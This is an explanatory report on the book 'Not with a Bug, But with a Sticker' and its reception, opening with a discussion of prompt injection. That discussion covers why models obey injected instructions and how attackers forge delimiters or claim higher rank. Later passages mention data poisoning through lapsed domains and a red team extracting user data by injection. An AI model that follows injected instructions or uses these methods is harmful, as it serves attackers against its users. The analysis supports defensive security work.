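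A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without authority can trick it into using its authority for them.

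He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. While a model reads a stranger's email, for example, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. SQL injection became public in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after developers had built the vulnerability into much of the web. He fears a similar wave of breaches.

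Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft are more hopeful. They expect better design to largely contain prompt injection, as it has buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw that was common in the early 2000s. The comparison is doubtful, because David C lists buffer overflows among the flaws that engineers can fix by separating data from instructions. But Bullwinkel and colleagues also tell developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output at all. They and David C therefore both rely heavily on protection around the model, despite their different expectations of the model itself.

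Schneier has moved towards the pessimists. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) analyse AI agents using a four-step cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. A pilot could generally trust his radar, but an agent may be observing a web page that its adversary wrote. They write that "a sticker fools computer vision, a string fools an LLM."

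Schneier and Raghavan say prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" and describe weaknesses in the usual remedies. Attackers can copy the marks developers use to show where untrusted text begins and ends, and can claim the higher rank if developers rank some instructions above others. Adding a second model gives attackers another target. They conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

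Schneier now places the main weakness of AI agents largely in the model itself. In 2020 he expected the surrounding software to be the lasting problem. Five years later he and Raghavan wrote that the vulnerability "isn't a defect—it's the feature working correctly", since a model that follows instructions in plain language will also follow an attacker's. He hasn't withdrawn the earlier essay, but its examples were mainly classifiers, which only produce a label, while an agent can send an email or run a program. The surrounding software still matters, because Schneier and Raghavan also find risks in an agent's tools and stored memory.

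They go too far when they write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". Evtimov and colleagues describe systems security as a set of principles for building secure systems from parts that include insecure ones, and David C's advice depends on this being possible. Schneier's later work on "promptware" also depends on it, if *Prompt injection is not the new SQL injection* (Heaton, 2026) is right that the lesson of that work is to assume the injection will succeed and block the stages that follow.

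### Cryptography is less settled than it looked

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, Schneier's example of a science that settled down. While testing unreleased models, each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic algorithms that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new American post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three days earlier, US agencies had also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

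The discovery weakens Schneier's prediction about ML. Cryptography seemed settled partly because experts had stopped finding serious faults in the main algorithms, and then AI found some. If that can happen in a field with sound mathematics, there is even less reason to expect that experts will permanently stop finding serious faults in ML.

The discovery doesn't refute Schneier's claim that attackers usually bypass encryption, since neither company reported that anyone had used the weaknesses to read real traffic. On 30 November, when the discovery was still a rumour, he wrote in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that there is "a big difference" between a publishable result and one that breaks real traffic, and that cryptographers assume breakthroughs will happen when they design algorithms.

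The NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Schneier had this kind of bulk attack in mind in 2020. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) said the announcement surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

Cryptographers at least have replacements ready. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Developers have no comparable standard for preventing prompt injection, because nobody has yet built a language model that can reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's.

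## How the book was received

*Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* won a lot of praise from people who knew its authors but drew little attention from anyone else. Sixteen people endorsed it in print, and Microsoft promoted it on two podcasts. No academic journal or security publication appears to have reviewed it, and a blogger wrote the fullest independent opinion.

### The endorsements

On the book's praise page, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called the book "essential reading" for anyone who wants to understand how AI will shape society. Frank Nagle, an assistant professor of business administration at Harvard, found the writing "accessible and enjoyable" despite the technical detail. Jason Chan, who used to lead information security at Netflix, liked its plain language and "plenty of references for further exploration". Rumman Chowdhury, the founder of Bias Buccaneers,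 called it "informative, engaging, and fun" and noted that it covered both human and technical remedies.

Publishers and authors ask for endorsements like these before publication and print the ones they like, so the lack of criticism in them is not evidence that the book had no faults.

At least four of the sixteen also had ties to the authors. Scott and Mark Russinovich were executives at Microsoft, Siva Kumar's employer. Russinovich, the technical head of Microsoft's cloud business, later wrote the red-teaming paper with Siva Kumar, Bullwinkel and colleagues. Nagle had written an article with Siva Kumar for *Harvard Business Review*, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for AI Insurance* (2020). Nate Fick used to run the security firm Endgame, where Anderson had been chief scientist.

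The more telling remarks came from people whose companies had no obvious reason to advertise the weaknesses of AI. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, expected "more and more people" to try to break AI systems as the systems became more capable. Vijay Bolina, DeepMind's chief information security officer, wanted the industry to secure AI systems "with haste". Their remarks are evidence that the leading AI companies took the problem seriously, but weaker evidence that the book is good.

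Most of the sixteen endorsements praise the writing or the importance of the subject. None repeats Wiley's claim that attacks are the greatest threat to AI systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, comes closest by forecasting "the certainty of pervasive adversarial AI attacks", but he doesn't rank them above other dangers.

Siva Kumar's biographies later presented this praise as the book's reception. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar* quotes Scott's "essential reading" and mentions "wide praise" from leaders at DeepMind and OpenAI. NACD's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, a speaker's page from an association of American company directors, does the same. Both give Scott's job, so readers can infer that he and Siva Kumar worked for the same company. Neither mentions that the quotation comes from the book's own endorsements,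 which include one each from DeepMind and OpenAI.

### Talks, podcasts and an audiobook

Listings for the authors' public events mostly repeated Wiley's description. Literary Portland's *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar & Hyrum Anderson*, which announced an appearance in May 2023, also described the book as written for a general audience and using "playful language". O'Reilly, which sells technical books by subscription, grades it "intermediate to advanced". One chapter has headings in pirate English, which suggests that Literary Portland's description is more accurate.

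On 2 October 2023 Siva Kumar gave an hour-long talk at Harvard, in a colloquium on cybersecurity and the law. One of the questions on the programme was whether the EU's AI Act addresses attacks on AI systems. In its announcement, the Berkman Klein Center wrote that the authors "propose" that cybersecurity threats are the most significant risk to AI systems in use, while the publisher, Wiley, states this as fact.

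The authors' employers provided much of the other publicity. Microsoft's BlueHat Podcast released a 48-minute episode with them in August 2023, and Robust Intelligence hosted their talk on the "key pillars of AI security". Ann Johnson interviewed them for Afternoon Cyber Tea that October and called the storytelling "exceptional". She had read the book before publication, and Siva Kumar recalled on the programme that she had urged him to set up Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2019. The authors gave their proceeds to charity, so royalties were not the motive, but both companies benefited from being associated with the subject.

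Ascent Audio released a seven-hour audiobook in November 2023. The publisher apparently expected people to listen to it for pleasure or on the way to work, but the release isn't evidence that many did.

### What independent readers made of it

The most prominent outside notice was Frank Bajak's August 2023 article for the Associated Press, *Don't expect quick fixes in 'red-teaming' of AI models*, which Fortune (2023) also published. The article reports on a contest at the DefCon hacker convention and quotes the authors' judgement that the state of security for text and image models is "pitiable". It also describes an example from their talks, in which a clip of a Beethoven concerto makes Amazon's Alexa order 100 frozen pizzas.

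Bajak also cited a survey from the book. Siva Kumar and Anderson had questioned more than 80 organisations and found that the vast majority had no plan for responding to data poisoning or dataset theft. Most of the industry, they wrote, "would not even know it happened". The survey that Siva Kumar and other colleagues published in 2020 covered only 28 organisations, so the newer one gives broader support to the claim that companies neglect the threat. However, Bajak gives no percentages and doesn't describe how Siva Kumar and Anderson chose the organisations.

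A news agency with no stake in the book treated its authors as credible experts. But Bajak used the book as a source for a story about chatbots and didn't assess it.

The blogger Curtis McHale began the book in May 2023, finished it in December and rated it "MAYBE" in his reading notes. The following month, however, McHale (2024) named it in *My Favourite 6 Books from 2023* as one of his three favourite non-fiction books of the year, out of 39 books read. He listed it as a source for blog posts as late as November 2025.

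McHale concluded from the book that AI systems are "brittle and not that smart" and that the people who invest in them want everyone to think otherwise. As one example, he noted that defences can protect some people better than others. In a model considered good, protection against attack was 70% for a white man's face and 17% for a black woman's. A company that published only the average would hide the difference, and an attacker who discovered it would know whom to impersonate.

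McHale treats hacking, biased data, mislabelled images and plain error as a single case against AI, which is broader than the book's argument. The 2024 post also mixes the book's findings with later news, such as the discovery of child abuse images in a large training dataset in December 2023. He rejects Anderson and Siva Kumar's advice to adopt AI. Anderson told Johnson that they were both optimists about it, but McHale finished the book not wanting to put anything personal into an AI system. His caution fits the book's account of broken defences at least as well as their optimism does.

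McHale's sharpest criticism, in which he wrote "LAZY Authors", concerns the references that Chan had praised. The book directs readers to a website for its sources, but the link was dead when McHale tried it because the authors had moved the page. He emailed them, and a few weeks later it still didn't work. He eventually found the list at another address, but it had no page numbers to connect each source with the statement it supported.

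The complaint is fair, because a reader who wants to check the claim about 415 COVID tools has to guess which entry on the list supports it. McHale also asked what would happen if the domain expired, and research that Anderson worked on suggests an answer. He and other researchers, including Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, bought the lapsed domains of websites that model builders used for training data, which let them control what those addresses supplied. Bajak reports that corrupting 0.01% of the data was enough to spoil a model. Siva Kumar put the cost at 60 dollars but left out that percentage. On a smaller scale, someone who bought the book's domain after it lapsed could control what readers found there, a risk that printed notes would have avoided.

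Other independent opinion is hard to find. The book's discussion page on the reader-review site Goodreads is empty. Help Net Security reviewed a practical guide on the same subject, John Sotiropoulos's *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, but searches turned up no comparable review of Siva Kumar and Anderson's book.

Searches found no scholarly work that cites the book, though a full citation index might well list some. Researchers would rarely cite it because it retells other people's experiments for the public, so anyone writing about the stop sign experiment can cite Eykholt and colleagues directly. The most obvious exception is the survey of 80 organisations, which is the authors' own.

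### Schneier's name

O'Reilly credits the print book to Siva Kumar, Anderson and Schneier. The Nile, a New Zealand bookseller, also lists all three as authors. The Technical University of Munich's library catalogue correctly credits only Siva Kumar and Anderson.

The booksellers may not have intended to mislead anyone. O'Reilly's entry for the audiobook names Shawn K. Jain, presumably the narrator, in place of Schneier, so the site seems to list contributors of every kind together. But Schneier was by far the best known of the three, and a shopper who recognised only his name could easily think he had co-written the 224-page book, when he contributed four pages at most.

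Beyond these listings, Schneier's part in the book attracted almost no comment. Neither Wiley's description nor the sixteen endorsers mention him. Johnson didn't ask about him, and McHale's notes begin with the introduction, which comes after the foreword. No review found for this report discusses the foreword. This may be partly because Schneier opens with decisions at scale, which a reader who wants to know how to fool a model doesn't need.

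Bajak quotes both Schneier and the book in his article but doesn't connect them. Schneier told Bajak that the DefCon contest resembled "computer security 30 years ago", with researchers "breaking stuff left and right". Schneier had made the same comparison with the 1990s in his 2020 essay, and it would have suited the book better than the Facebook calculation did.

Schneier later drew attention to Siva Kumar's work without mentioning the book. In *On Generative AI Security*, Schneier (February 2025) recommended the eight lessons in the Microsoft red-teaming paper over the three "takeaways" in the company's blog post about it.

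### Published as chatbots took over

Within three months of the book's publication, some 2,200 people competed at DefCon to find flaws in eight large language models, in a contest that White House officials had backed. That made Wiley's description of the book plainly out of date where it said that public attention to the security of AI "has never been scarcer".

"Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker" was finished before ChatGPT became popular, and its table of contents has no heading on chatbots, prompt injection or jailbreaks. The book does cover text models, as Bajak's quotation shows, but a reader who wanted to learn what could go wrong with ChatGPT would have had to work out much of the answer alone.

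As he read, McHale wrote that ChatGPT would be broken, next to a note that researchers break every new defence. He also wondered whether somebody could use the AI search in Notion, a note-taking service, to steal other customers' data. The book had led him to suspect this kind of attack but had not given him its name, prompt injection. Microsoft's red team later used prompt injection to extract users' private data from a product, which is close to what he had in mind.

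He didn't complain about the timing, and several endorsers considered it a strength. Chan and Brundage both called the book timely, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, welcomed it as arriving "not a moment too soon". The timing helped the book's publicity, because excitement about chatbots gave reporters and conference organisers a reason to seek out the authors.

Some chapters have probably aged better than others. Poisoning matters more now that developers train models on text from across the web, and the economic argument doesn't depend on the type of model. The account of who can attack a model has dated most, and it was too reassuring. Even Papernot had to learn some machine learning before he could break a model, but by October 2023 Siva Kumar was saying that "anybody with a browser" could look for failures in language models.

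Siva Kumar has since updated the material in talks and papers rather than a new edition. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, introduced him as the book's author for a talk on eight red-teaming lessons from work at Microsoft. According to Black Hat MEA's *Ram Shankar*, he spoke at the security conference on 3 December 2025 about attacking more than 100 generative AI applications, then signed copies of the book.
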